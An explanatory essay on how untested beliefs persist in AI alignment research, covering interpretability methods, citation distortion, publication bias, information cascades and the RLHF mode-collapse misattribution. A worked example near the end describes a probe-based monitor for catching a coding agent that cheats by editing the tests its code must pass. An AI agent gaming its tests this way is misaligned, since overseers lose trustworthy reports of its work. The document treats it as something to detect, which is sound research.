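# Untested beliefs in AI alignment research and how to check them

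## What an inherited belief is, and the background needed to judge one

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that do what their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they don't. Much of the work is experimental, and a new project takes most of its starting assumptions from published papers and colleagues. An inherited belief, or folk belief, is a claim that a project relies on because the literature or colleagues repeat it, but that nobody has tested in the conditions where the project uses it. Such a belief may well be true.

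A negative belief is a belief that something does not work or cannot be done, such as that nobody can interpret single neurons. A positive belief is a belief that a method works, or that a measurement captures what it is named for, such as that a "truth probe" tracks truth. A check is a small experiment meant to show whether a belief is true in the setting where a project relies on it. A reversal is a later result that overturns a belief or limits it to narrower conditions.

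Many of the documented reversals come from interpretability, the branch of alignment research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from the numbers inside it. Readers need some vocabulary to judge these reversals, and one example is enough to explain most of it.

### A film review inside a language model

Suppose a language model is given the review "The first hour drags, but the ending is wonderful." The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, so the list for "wonderful" can include the information that the word describes the ending. An MLP block then processes each token's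 list separately.

In simplified form, the MLP block multiplies the list by a matrix to get a much longer list, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. A neuron is one entry of the longer list, taken after the nonlinear function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense. Each layer of the open model Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons.

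The network may represent somewhere in its activations that the review praises the ending. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of proportions among the activations. "Praise", "complaint about pace" and "text about cinema" are plausible features here. It would be convenient if each feature had its own neuron, but researchers who looked inside networks kept finding polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is an image-model neuron that was active on cats' faces and also on car fronts.

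The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay guide to the field, illustrates the idea with pairs. In the review example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean praise, 1 and 3 slow pace, and 2 and 3 an actor's name. Three neurons give only three pairs, but ten give 45 and a hundred give 4,950. However, overlapping pairs can be ambiguous. Praise and slow pace together activate all three neurons, as do praise and an actor's name, so the scheme works only while few features are active at once.

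Polysemanticity is an observation about a neuron, while superposition is a hypothesis about how the network stores features. The distinction is in the title of the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A researcher can accept the observation and reject the hypothesis. For example, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now attributes the messy neurons of one early image model mainly to its architecture and to weak tools.

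A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite activations as a few active units out of many, in the hope that each unit is one feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

$$z(x) = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}(z) = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

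Here $x$ is the model's activation vector at one token, with $d_{\text{model}}$ entries. The vector $z(x)$ holds the activations of the SAE's units and has $d_{\text{SAE}}$ entries, far more than $d_{\text{model}}$. The encoder learns the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets weak units to zero. The decoder learns the matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{dec}}$, and outputs $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of $x$. Row $f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that unit $f$ contributes to the reconstruction, and researchers usually treat that row as the feature. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_0$, where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each nonzero unit.

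This procedure produces units without labels. Someone has to work out afterwards what each unit responds to, for example that unit 4,071 is active on praise. When there are many units, researchers use a language model to label them. An SAE experiment can fail because a unit is mislabeled, even if the unit itself is good.

To build a linear probe, the researcher first picks the property, then collects labelled reviews and trains a simple classifier on the activations. The classifier computes a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$, with learned weights $w$ and offset $b$, and a high score means "favourable". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limits its probes to $k$ neurons and varies $k$ to show how widely a network spreads a property over its neurons. Jørgensen and Hansen regard an SAE as a collection of linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet.

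A probe's quality depends on its training examples. If all the favourable film reviews in the training set end in exclamation marks, the probe may have learned to detect punctuation rather than praise. Testing it out of distribution, on data of a different kind from the training data, can help catch this. The test data could be restaurant reviews, or favourable film reviews written in a restrained style.

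The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three favourable film reviews the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unfavourable ones 0.6 and 0.2. The favourable review scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Even a perfect AUROC doesn't show that the probe was worth building. Judging that requires a baseline, the simplest competing method, which for film reviews might be a list of words such as "wonderful" and "dull". If the word list also reaches 0.83, the comparison gives no reason to prefer the probe.

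Probes and SAEs read activations, and steering changes them. While the model runs, the researcher adds something to the activations, or sets part of them to a chosen value, and looks at what the model then writes. To steer with an SAE, Jørgensen and Hansen hold one unit, $f$, at a value $\alpha$:

$$x_{\text{int}} = \hat{x}(z_{\text{int}}) + \big(x - \hat{x}(z(x))\big), \qquad z_{\text{int}} = z(x)\odot(1-m) + \alpha m.$$

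The mask $m$ is a list with a 1 at position $f$ and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so $z_{\text{int}}$ is $z(x)$ with entry $f$ replaced by $\alpha$. The bracket in the first equation is the part of $x$ that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and adding it back keeps the SAE's errors out of the experiment. The result, $x_{\text{int}}$, replaces $x$ in the rest of the computation. Substituting the decoder cancels most of the terms and leaves $x_{\text{int}} = x + (\alpha - z_f(x))\,d_f$, where $z_f(x)$ is the unit's original activation and $d_f$ is row $f$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The intervention therefore changes $x$ only along the direction $d_f$. If unit $f$ represents praise, a high $\alpha$ should make the model continue a lukewarm review enthusiastically. A probe cannot provide this kind of causal evidence, because it may pick up information that the model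 never uses.

The last concept is the circuit, a small set of components that together account for a model's behaviour on a task. To test a candidate circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it (they replace those activations with zero or with an average) and see how much of the behaviour survives. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a standard score called faithfulness:

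$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

In this formula $m$ measures the behaviour, averaged over test inputs, such as how strongly the model prefers "is" to "are" after "the ending"; it no longer stands for a mask. $M$ is the intact model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit left working, and $\varnothing$ is the model with all the candidate components ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. A companion score, completeness, replaces $C$ with the model *without* the circuit and should be near 0.

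Circuits can be very small. Suppose the review continues "It is an". In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". The model's predictions barely changed when they kept those six, plus four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and ablated the other neurons in the same six layers.

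### How a belief comes to lack its test

Sometimes nobody has run the test. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They used this circuit to introduce the idea of superposition, interpreting the spread as a form of storage from which later neurons would recover the car feature. They inferred the recovery step from this single example. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no second published circuit of the right shape.

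In most documented cases, somebody did run an experiment, but in narrow conditions, and other people repeated the conclusion without mentioning them. Steering with SAEs is an example. Wu and colleagues concluded from their benchmark, AxBench, that "even simple baselines outperform" SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the test used ready-made labels for the SAE's units and the same steering strength for all of them. With labels drawn from human-tagged text and a strength chosen for each unit, they got SAEs to perform close to the benchmark's fine-tuning method, though still worse than plain prompting. The original result holds for the set-up that produced it, but it doesn't establish the broader claim that SAEs cannot steer.

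That "most" is probably partly a selection effect. A reversal requires a published result, and a belief with no experiment behind it gives critics little to challenge. Untested beliefs may therefore be more common than the record suggests.

A belief can also rest on a good test that has gone out of date. In 2023 Anthropic researchers had a rater score the neurons of a small one-layer language model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, Cammarata estimated in 2026 that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation) have one main function. These figures come from different models, tools and criteria, so they don't establish a trend. *LLMs are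 not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) also disputes the newer picture, reporting that among 23 open models, larger ones need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact. Even so, a project that starts in late 2026 and cites the 2023 scores as a reason to avoid neurons relies on evidence about other models.

### Why negative and positive beliefs last

People who believe a method doesn't work rarely run the experiment that could prove them wrong. This is reasonable, because nobody wants to spend three months confirming that something doesn't work. But the resulting lack of successes looks like evidence for the belief, even though the belief partly caused it. Arora and colleagues describe something close to this in circuit research, where most methods used either coarse components or SAE-like units "out of a belief that the neuron basis is uninterpretable". Leaving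 neurons out would itself keep the number of good published neuron circuits low.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, worries that the same mechanism can steer people away from whole topics that turn out to matter, having watched neural networks go from a supposed dead end to the centre of AI. Potts recommends judging individual claims instead of dismissing whole areas. That is sensible advice for single beliefs too, because "neurons are uninterpretable" combines claims about several models, tools and purposes, and some of them can be false while others are true.

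Positive beliefs last because later work builds on them. Once a few papers have used a probe as a truth detector, the next paper cites them, and the citations look like confirmation even if every one of those papers assumed that the probe detects truth. Interpretability methods make this easier because they nearly always return a result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotional content. They found these regions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical comparisons. The 2025 paper describes similar artefacts in AI, where probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which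 have learned nothing. Finding a unit that is active on film reviews is therefore weak evidence of anything if an untrained network would also have one.

The two kinds of belief therefore need different checks. One well-controlled success under the relevant conditions is enough to refute a categorical belief that something cannot be done. Testing a positive belief requires a comparison that could count against it, using a simple baseline, a random network or a new kind of data. Further successes without such a comparison add very little support.

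### Was it widespread, was it untested, did it delay work?

When a belief is overturned, the claims that everybody held it, that nobody had checked it, and that years were lost because of it each need their own evidence.

The easiest thing to establish is whether a belief was widespread, but papers that overturn the belief are biased evidence, because they look more important if everybody held it. Arora and colleagues, for example, write that it is "generally believed" that neurons are a poor basis for analysis, and Tigges and colleagues write much the same. Better evidence comes from what researchers built and from writers with no stake in the reversal. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe that most current interpretability tools use learned features, directions in activation space or verbal descriptions, and that few use neurons.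 They are also arguing for neurons, but anyone can check this claim against the tools. Astral Codex Ten, which has no such stake, presents it to lay readers as settled history that researchers looked for a neuron for each concept and quickly learned that there were no such neurons. Together these make a fair case that the belief was common.

To show that a belief was untested, one has to find the original experiment and check whether it used the same part of the network, a similar model and the same task as the present use, and whether it included a fair competitor. A belief is seldom completely untested. Researchers had tested the neuron belief repeatedly. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists, among others, a 2013 study of image models in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons, and a 2020 study of a small language model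 whose neurons each responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. These studies did not test neurons as parts of circuits in a large language model.

Delay is the hardest to show. Good evidence would be a project that was dropped or never funded because of the belief, and some sign that it could have succeeded at the time. Records of such projects are rare, and most of the evidence is researchers' own testimony. Cammarata writes that the evidence for superposition convinced "much of the field, including me". This testimony is first-hand and goes against Cammarata's own earlier work, but it comes from an essay written to argue that the field took a wrong turn. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, reported that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Such an announcement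 is good evidence of where effort went, but much weaker evidence of what the same people would have achieved on other problems.

The tools to test a belief may also not have existed yet. Arora and colleagues needed two changes to make neuron circuits as small as SAE circuits. The first, measuring the neurons themselves instead of the MLP block's output as earlier comparisons had done, was possible years earlier. The second, a better way of scoring each neuron's contribution, dates only from 2025. Someone who doubted the neuron belief in 2023 could probably have closed much of the gap in circuit size, but not all of it.

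## Finding the experiment behind a belief

Before anyone tests an inherited belief, it is worth spending an afternoon finding out what the belief rests on. The reading can make an experiment unnecessary, because the original test covers the present use after all, or because somebody's documentation contradicts the belief outright. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the belief as a sentence that a result could contradict.
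2. Follow its citations back to the first paper that reports data of its own.
3. Record that experiment's model, data, layer, metric and baseline. For a belief about training, also record how the developers trained the model.
4. List everything that differs from the present use, and mark the differences that could plausibly change the result.
5. Class the belief as never tested, tested only in narrower conditions, or tested well but on models or tools that are now out of date.

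The next step depends on the class. A belief that nobody has tested needs a first experiment. If the test was narrow, the easiest check is usually to repeat it with only the most worrying difference changed. An outdated test needs a rerun on a current model, ideally with the old scoring rules, so that any change in the result comes from the model rather than the scoring.

Step 1 takes the most thought. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) shows how to do it by improving one hypothesis several times. The first version is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" (a DNN is a deep neural network), which no result could contradict because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The second predicts that researchers will find feature-selective neurons. That could be false, but finding some would mean little without knowing how many to expect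 by chance. The third predicts that ablating such neurons will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to the neurons' selectivity. It also includes a rival hypothesis that networks rely more on directions spread across many neurons, in which case ablating those directions should do more damage.

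The same method works on inherited beliefs. For example, "The praise probe works" could become "On restaurant reviews, the probe's AUROC is at least 0.05 higher than a word list's." The 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, but writing it down before the experiment stops anyone from changing it later.

In step 2, the citation trail can end before it reaches any data. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traces claims about irrigation's share of food and water through networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It counts a document as a dead end if it makes the claim without citing anything, or if it is cited for the claim but doesn't make it. Either kind of dead end is a reason to class the belief as untested until somebody finds an experiment another way.

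### Citations that drop the conditions

The best measurements of how citations distort a claim come from medicine. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the belief that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce and are damaged by β-amyloid, the protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that addressed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them that concerned it.

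Four papers with supportive data had become authorities in this network. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of these, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients. The researchers found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, while a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. The four supportive papers still received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

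Some authors did cite contrary data but changed its meaning. One paper had found no β-amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation, and over the next ten years those three citations grew into 7,848 chains of supportive citations. Other citations presented a hypothesis as fact. The original laboratory had suggested that amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited this as support for stating that the deposits do come first. Of the 37 citations for that sub-claim, nine were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

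The belief spread in large part through review papers. About 95% of all supportive citation paths ran through four reviews by the same research group, none of which reported new data on the claim. Grant proposals also relied on the belief. Greenberg obtained nine that had been funded and found biased or invented support for it in eight.

Nearly every reader who followed citations backwards in this network would have reached the four supportive papers, because hardly anybody cited the other six. Step 2 therefore needs a second search, by topic, for other experiments on the same question. Counting laboratories and datasets instead of papers also helps.

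Greenberg studied only one belief, chosen for its importance to patients, and did not test whether it was true. Classifying the citations required judgement, although a second investigator checked the extracted text for 17% of the papers. The percentages don't measure how often AI researchers do the same. But the mechanism needs no special conditions, and a title such as "Even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders" is easy to repeat as a slogan.

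### Results that nobody publishes

A reader can trace every citation correctly and still get a false picture, if the experiments that contradicted the belief never became papers. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, built a mathematical model of this. Researchers test a claim again and again. When the claim is false, a test supports it by mistake with probability $\alpha$. When the claim is true, a test wrongly contradicts it with probability $\beta$. Supportive results reach print with probability $\rho_1$ and contradictory ones with probability $\rho_0$. The share of published tests that support a *false* claim is then

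$$\omega_F = \frac{\alpha\rho_1}{\alpha\rho_1 + (1-\alpha)\rho_0}.$$

Suppose 100 teams test a false claim, with a false positive rate of $\alpha = 0.05$ and a false negative rate of $\beta = 0.4$. About 5 get a supportive result and 95 a contradictory one. If journals publish all the supportive results and one in ten of the others, readers see 5 papers for the claim and 9 or 10 against it. At these error rates, a supportive result multiplies a careful reader's odds that the claim is true by $0.6/0.05 = 12$, while a contradictory one divides them by only $0.95/0.4$, or about 2.4. Five supportive papers and ten contradictory ones therefore leave the reader's odds about 44 times higher than at the start, even though most of the papers contradict the claim. The reader's arithmetic is correct, but the reader has wrongly assumed that all 100 results were published.

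At these error rates and with strict standards of proof, Nissen and colleagues found that a false claim was likely to become accepted as fact unless results contradicting it were at least 20% as likely to be published as results supporting it. Some fields fall below that threshold. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of the 38 positive studies, 37 were published as positive. Of the 24 negative studies, 3 were published as negative, and the investigators recast another 5 as positive.

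Asking for more published evidence doesn't always help. When few contradictory results are published, each new paper on a false claim makes readers more confident in it, on average. With a false-positive rate of 25%, stricter standards of evidence made false claims more likely to be accepted when fewer than about 30% of contradictory results were published.

Journals want results that contradict a claim nearly everyone accepts, because such results are news. When the publication rate for contradictory results in the model rose with belief in the claim, fewer false claims became accepted. If alignment research works similarly, a well-known belief such as the one about neurons is more likely to be corrected than a minor assumption in a methods section, which nobody would become known for refuting.

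This model fits positive beliefs best. Several teams may try a published probe, find it no better than a word list, and move on without writing up the result. When the belief is that a method doesn't work, unpublished failures support it. Such beliefs probably spread more through conversation than through citation, so the search in step 2 may find nothing. In that case, it helps to ask the people who hold the belief what they tried, on which model, and for how long. An answer like "Two of us spent a week on it with GPT-2" is weak evidence, but it is more than the literature contains, and it can be used directly in steps 3 and 4.

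### Following people who seem to know

Conversation can also mislead people through an information cascade, in which they sensibly copy earlier choices instead of acting on their own evidence, so nobody else learns what that evidence was. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch analysed such cascades in 1992, and a simple version shows how little evidence a consensus can contain.

Suppose researchers decide one after another whether a method works. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier researchers' choices, but not their evidence. In a tie, researchers follow their own evidence. The first researcher has only their own evidence to follow. The second also follows their own, because evidence that conflicts with the first choice creates a tie. Others can therefore infer both researchers' evidence from their choices. Both are right with probability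 $0.7^2 = 0.49$, both are wrong with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and they disagree with probability 0.42.

If they conflict, they cancel out, and the next two researchers start afresh. If they agree, the third researcher is outvoted two to one even with contrary evidence, and copies. So does everybody afterwards, since the third choice revealed nothing new. Only the two agreeing outcomes end the process, so the probability that the crowd settles on the wrong answer is

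$$\frac{0.09}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 0.155.$$

Every researcher in this story reasons carefully. The third sees two earlier choices that contradict their one piece of evidence, and is right to think the first two researchers have a 70% chance of being correct. But the fiftieth researcher to agree adds no new evidence, and the chance of error stays at 15.5% however large the crowd becomes. If the first 15 researchers had shared their evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only 5% of the time.

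The 15.5% is an illustration, not an estimate for any field, because real researchers read one another's results and their evidence is neither equally good nor independent. The model still shows why asking colleagues what they saw is more useful than asking whether they believe the claim. It also shows that a cascade is fragile, because one openly reported contrary result, even if it is no more reliable than anyone's private evidence, reduces the crowd's lead from two to one, so the next researcher's own evidence can again affect their conclusion.

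Greenberg suspected that the amyloid belief was a cascade, and noted that in medicine claims can survive even after the evidence against them is exposed, which in theory should end them. One reason is that researchers benefit from adopting an accepted belief, because it gives them a hypothesis with support in the literature, which a grant proposal needs.

### An early diagnosis inside interpretability

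Citations, missing papers and cascades explain how a belief spreads once somebody holds it. Leavitt and Morcos wrote about an earlier stage, when researchers accept a method because its output looks right. Their position paper examined two popular families of methods.

The first was saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most for a network's decision, such as the ears in a photograph of a cat. Adebayo and colleagues had tested several in 2018 by replacing the trained network's parameters with random ones. Many of the methods produced nearly the same picture as before, and many of the pictures resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the network. People find edges meaningful, so the pictures looked like explanations. In another study, by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, volunteers who saw saliency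 maps were no better at predicting a network's answers than volunteers who did not. Researchers had meanwhile applied such methods to medical images.

The second case was single neurons. Radford and colleagues had found a neuron in a language network that seemed to track sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated it, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. But ablation removes a neuron from a network that learned to depend on it, so it can't show whether the network needed such neurons in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos had tested this more directly by training networks with a penalty on class selectivity, meaning how much a neuron's response differs between classes of input. The networks largely managed without selectivity, and some performed better.

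The saliency diagnosis is the stronger of the two, because almost any user of these methods could have run the random-network control. The neuron evidence was more mixed. Leavitt and Morcos also cite work by Dalvi and colleagues in which ablating neurons selective for linguistic features did *more* damage than ablating less selective ones. Based on the evidence as a whole, Leavitt and Morcos concluded that researchers should concentrate on properties spread across many neurons. This advice was reasonable in 2020, but much of it rested on class selectivity, a narrower property than usefulness in a circuit. Someone who cites the paper today against neuron circuits in large language models has skipped step 4.

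Researchers can inherit even their criteria for judging a method from earlier work. The main version of *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* accepts a proposed requirement that two networks with identical outputs should get identical saliency maps. The workshop version, by the same two researchers, is more cautious, since someone who cares how a network reaches its answer would want the maps to differ.

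### A full trace: RLHF and mode collapse

On 8 November 2022 the AI safety company Conjecture published a post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, then titled "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Mode collapse here means that a model produces a few particular outputs very often even though many others would be reasonable. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, is trained to predict their preferences. A reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly PPO, then adjusts the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model.

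*Mysteries of mode collapse* reports a careful comparison of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text. When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often assigned its next token a probability above 99%. When it was asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, its most likely answer by far was 97, while davinci's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely than the rest. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of the reply about bugs, text-davinci-002 usually adapted for a few words and then returned to the same ending.

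janus also checked the obvious deflationary explanation, that the model simply behaved as if somebody had turned down its temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the text dissolved into nonsense before the model escaped its favourite phrases. Whatever had happened to this model was more than a change in one setting.

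The belief in the title could be written as a testable sentence: "OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and this training made its outputs less varied than they would otherwise have been." The first half can be checked against the record without an experiment.

The belief that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model was also wrong. It traces back to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022). The main text describes RLHF as the core technique behind the InstructGPT models and announces that these models are now the default on OpenAI's API. A footnote adds that the models on the API are updated versions, made with the same human feedback data but a "similar but slightly different training method". A reader who stopped at the main text would come away with the mistaken belief. The footnote had been public for more than nine months when janus's post appeared.

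janus published a correction on 19 November, after hearing from several credible sources. Fuller documentation followed. As commenters on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* reported, OpenAI's new index of its models listed text-davinci-002 under a method called FeedME. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given texts. Here the texts were demonstrations that people had written, and model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The index listed the next model, text-davinci-003, as the one with reinforcement learning. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* gives the same account, and so does *OpenAI models overview GPT 3 vs 4* (2023), a blog's copy of OpenAI's own models page.

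Steps 3 and 4 then give the following record.

| | What janus studied | What the belief claimed or implied |
|---|---|---|
| Model | text-davinci-002 | RLHF models in general |
| Training | Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and top-rated outputs | Reinforcement learning against a reward model |
| Data | Hand-written prompts: questions, random numbers, stories | Open-ended text of any kind |
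| Layer | None; output probabilities only | None |
| Metric | Token probabilities and reading of samples | A general loss of variety |
| Baseline | davinci | The same model before RLHF |

A second gap, which janus pointed out, is the baseline. OpenAI probably made text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning code-davinci-002, not davinci. This seems to matter little for the random-number test, where davinci and code-davinci-002 behaved much alike. But in any other comparison between davinci and text-davinci-002, differences could come from earlier training as well as from fine-tuning.

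The claim that RLHF caused the outputs to collapse therefore belongs in the "never tested" class, even though the post containing it reported many experiments. Those experiments showed that the outputs had collapsed, but none tested the cause by varying the training method while holding everything else fixed.

janus's account of how the belief formed resembles a cascade, with silence in the place of earlier choices. Over several months janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and took the lack of contradiction from apparently well-informed people as confirmation. The post thanks people at Anthropic and OpenAI for discussions. RLHF was also an attractive explanation, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for finding high-scoring outputs and gives it no reason of its own to keep the alternatives. janus later called the episode a "misinformation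 cascade". That testimony, and the other articles and posts janus found making the same assumption, are fair evidence that the belief was common. There is little sign that it delayed any work. The correction came eleven days after the post, and the observations remained useful under a different heading.

The original post described two cases where reinforcement learning apparently did cause mode collapse, so replacing the old belief with "RLHF does not cause mode collapse" would be a mistake. In one, OpenAI researchers trained a summariser too hard against its reward model, and it wrote every summary in the same misspelled template. In the other, which janus got from Paul Christiano, a model trained too hard for positive sentiment steered every story into a wedding party. Both models were over-trained, deliberately or accidentally, and the second case is an anecdote, so they show what RLHF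 can do at an extreme but not what it does in ordinary use.

RLHF may also have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly. A commenter on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* asked Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, which models had produced the top-rated outputs used to fine-tune it. Leike answered that the outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few if any from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF and already showed mode collapse, fine-tuning on their outputs would have passed it on to text-davinci-002. Leike didn't say how OpenAI had trained them.

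*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* made the first attempt to test the effect itself, in March 2023. It defines collapse as a large rise in a model's confidence and a fall in the entropy of its outputs (entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many continuations). Text-davinci-002 showed more collapse than models with RLHF, and some RLHF models had higher entropy than their base models. One commenter had the opposite impression from working with samples. To them, text-davinci-003, the RLHF model, seemed more collapsed than 002, and 002 more than davinci, though they added that davinci might not be a fair baseline.

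Both could be right, because low entropy on one set of prompts and sameness across many samples are different measurements. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI's models may also differ in their data and earlier training. A commenter on janus's correction had already proposed isolating it by training several models with different methods on known data and comparing their outputs. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a later, broader statement of the belief, attributes the loss of variety to post-training, the training that follows text prediction, and names both RLHF and instruction-tuning. This fits text-davinci-002 better than the original title did. A project that only needs varied text can use the broader claim as a warning and measure variety in its own model. A plan to restore variety by replacing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning depends on the narrower claim that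 RLHF causes the loss, and text-davinci-002 is evidence against that plan.

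## Deciding which beliefs are worth testing

Researchers who trace a project's beliefs usually find more that are untested, or tested only in narrow conditions, than they have time to test. *Deciding what to replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same problem in psychology. It defines a claim's replication value as the maximum expected benefit of repeating the study behind it, which depends on how much certainty about the claim matters and how uncertain the claim is now. The Stroop effect (people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour) has a low replication value because hundreds of psychology classes reproduce it every year.

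Both factors matter for inherited beliefs too. A psychologist who changes the conditions of a study and gets a different result can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new conditions mattered. Researchers testing an inherited belief can often leave that question open, because they only need to know whether the belief holds in their own project's conditions.

### Listing what a plan depends on

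Suppose a team plans to spend six months, or 126 working days, building a monitor for an AI coding agent. The monitor will use a linear probe on the agent's activations to flag when the agent is about to cheat, for example by editing the tests its code is supposed to pass.

To find the positive beliefs, the team can go through the plan and ask what would have to be true for each step to be worth doing. Negative beliefs are harder to spot, because they show up as steps that the plan leaves out. It helps to ask why the team rejected the cheaper or more obvious option. For this project the list might include:

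- A probe trained on short, staged examples of cheating also works on long, real transcripts.
- Human raters agree about which transcripts contain cheating.
- Single neurons are no use here, so the team has to train an SAE first.
- The same probe will work on next year's model.

### What one test is worth

The expected net value of a test, in working days, is

$$V = p\,d\,W - (1-p)\,f\,C - t.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the belief is false, $d$ is the chance that the test detects a false belief, and $W$ is the work that the discovery saves. If the belief is true, the test may still raise a false alarm, with probability $f$, and the team then spends $C$ days finding out that nothing is wrong. The test takes $t$ days. For a negative belief, "false" means that the method works, and $W$ is the work that the team would have put into avoiding the method.

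Take the belief about real transcripts, with purely illustrative numbers. The team sees a 15% chance that it is false. A three-day test would catch the problem 70% of the time and save all 126 days. It would raise a false alarm 10% of the time, at a cost of 10 days. The net value is

$$0.15 \times 0.7 \times 126 \;-\; 0.85 \times 0.1 \times 10 \;-\; 3 \approx 9.4 \text{ days}.$$

The 15% is a guess, but the decision doesn't depend much on it. With the other numbers fixed, the test is worth running whenever the belief has more than about a 4.5% chance of being false. Skipping it therefore requires about 95.5% confidence in the belief, which needs good evidence. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers repeated the tests of 274 published claims, and only 151 (55%) held up. This is a reason to be wary of giving a published claim a 96% chance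 of being true, though it isn't a base rate for alignment research.

$W$ needs the most care, because it is the work the team would otherwise waste, not the length of the project. If the probe's failure would become obvious after 30 days anyway, $W$ is 30 and the net value falls to −0.7 days. Ordinary work can take a long time to expose an error, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team found in its year on SAEs, and tests are worth most in those cases.

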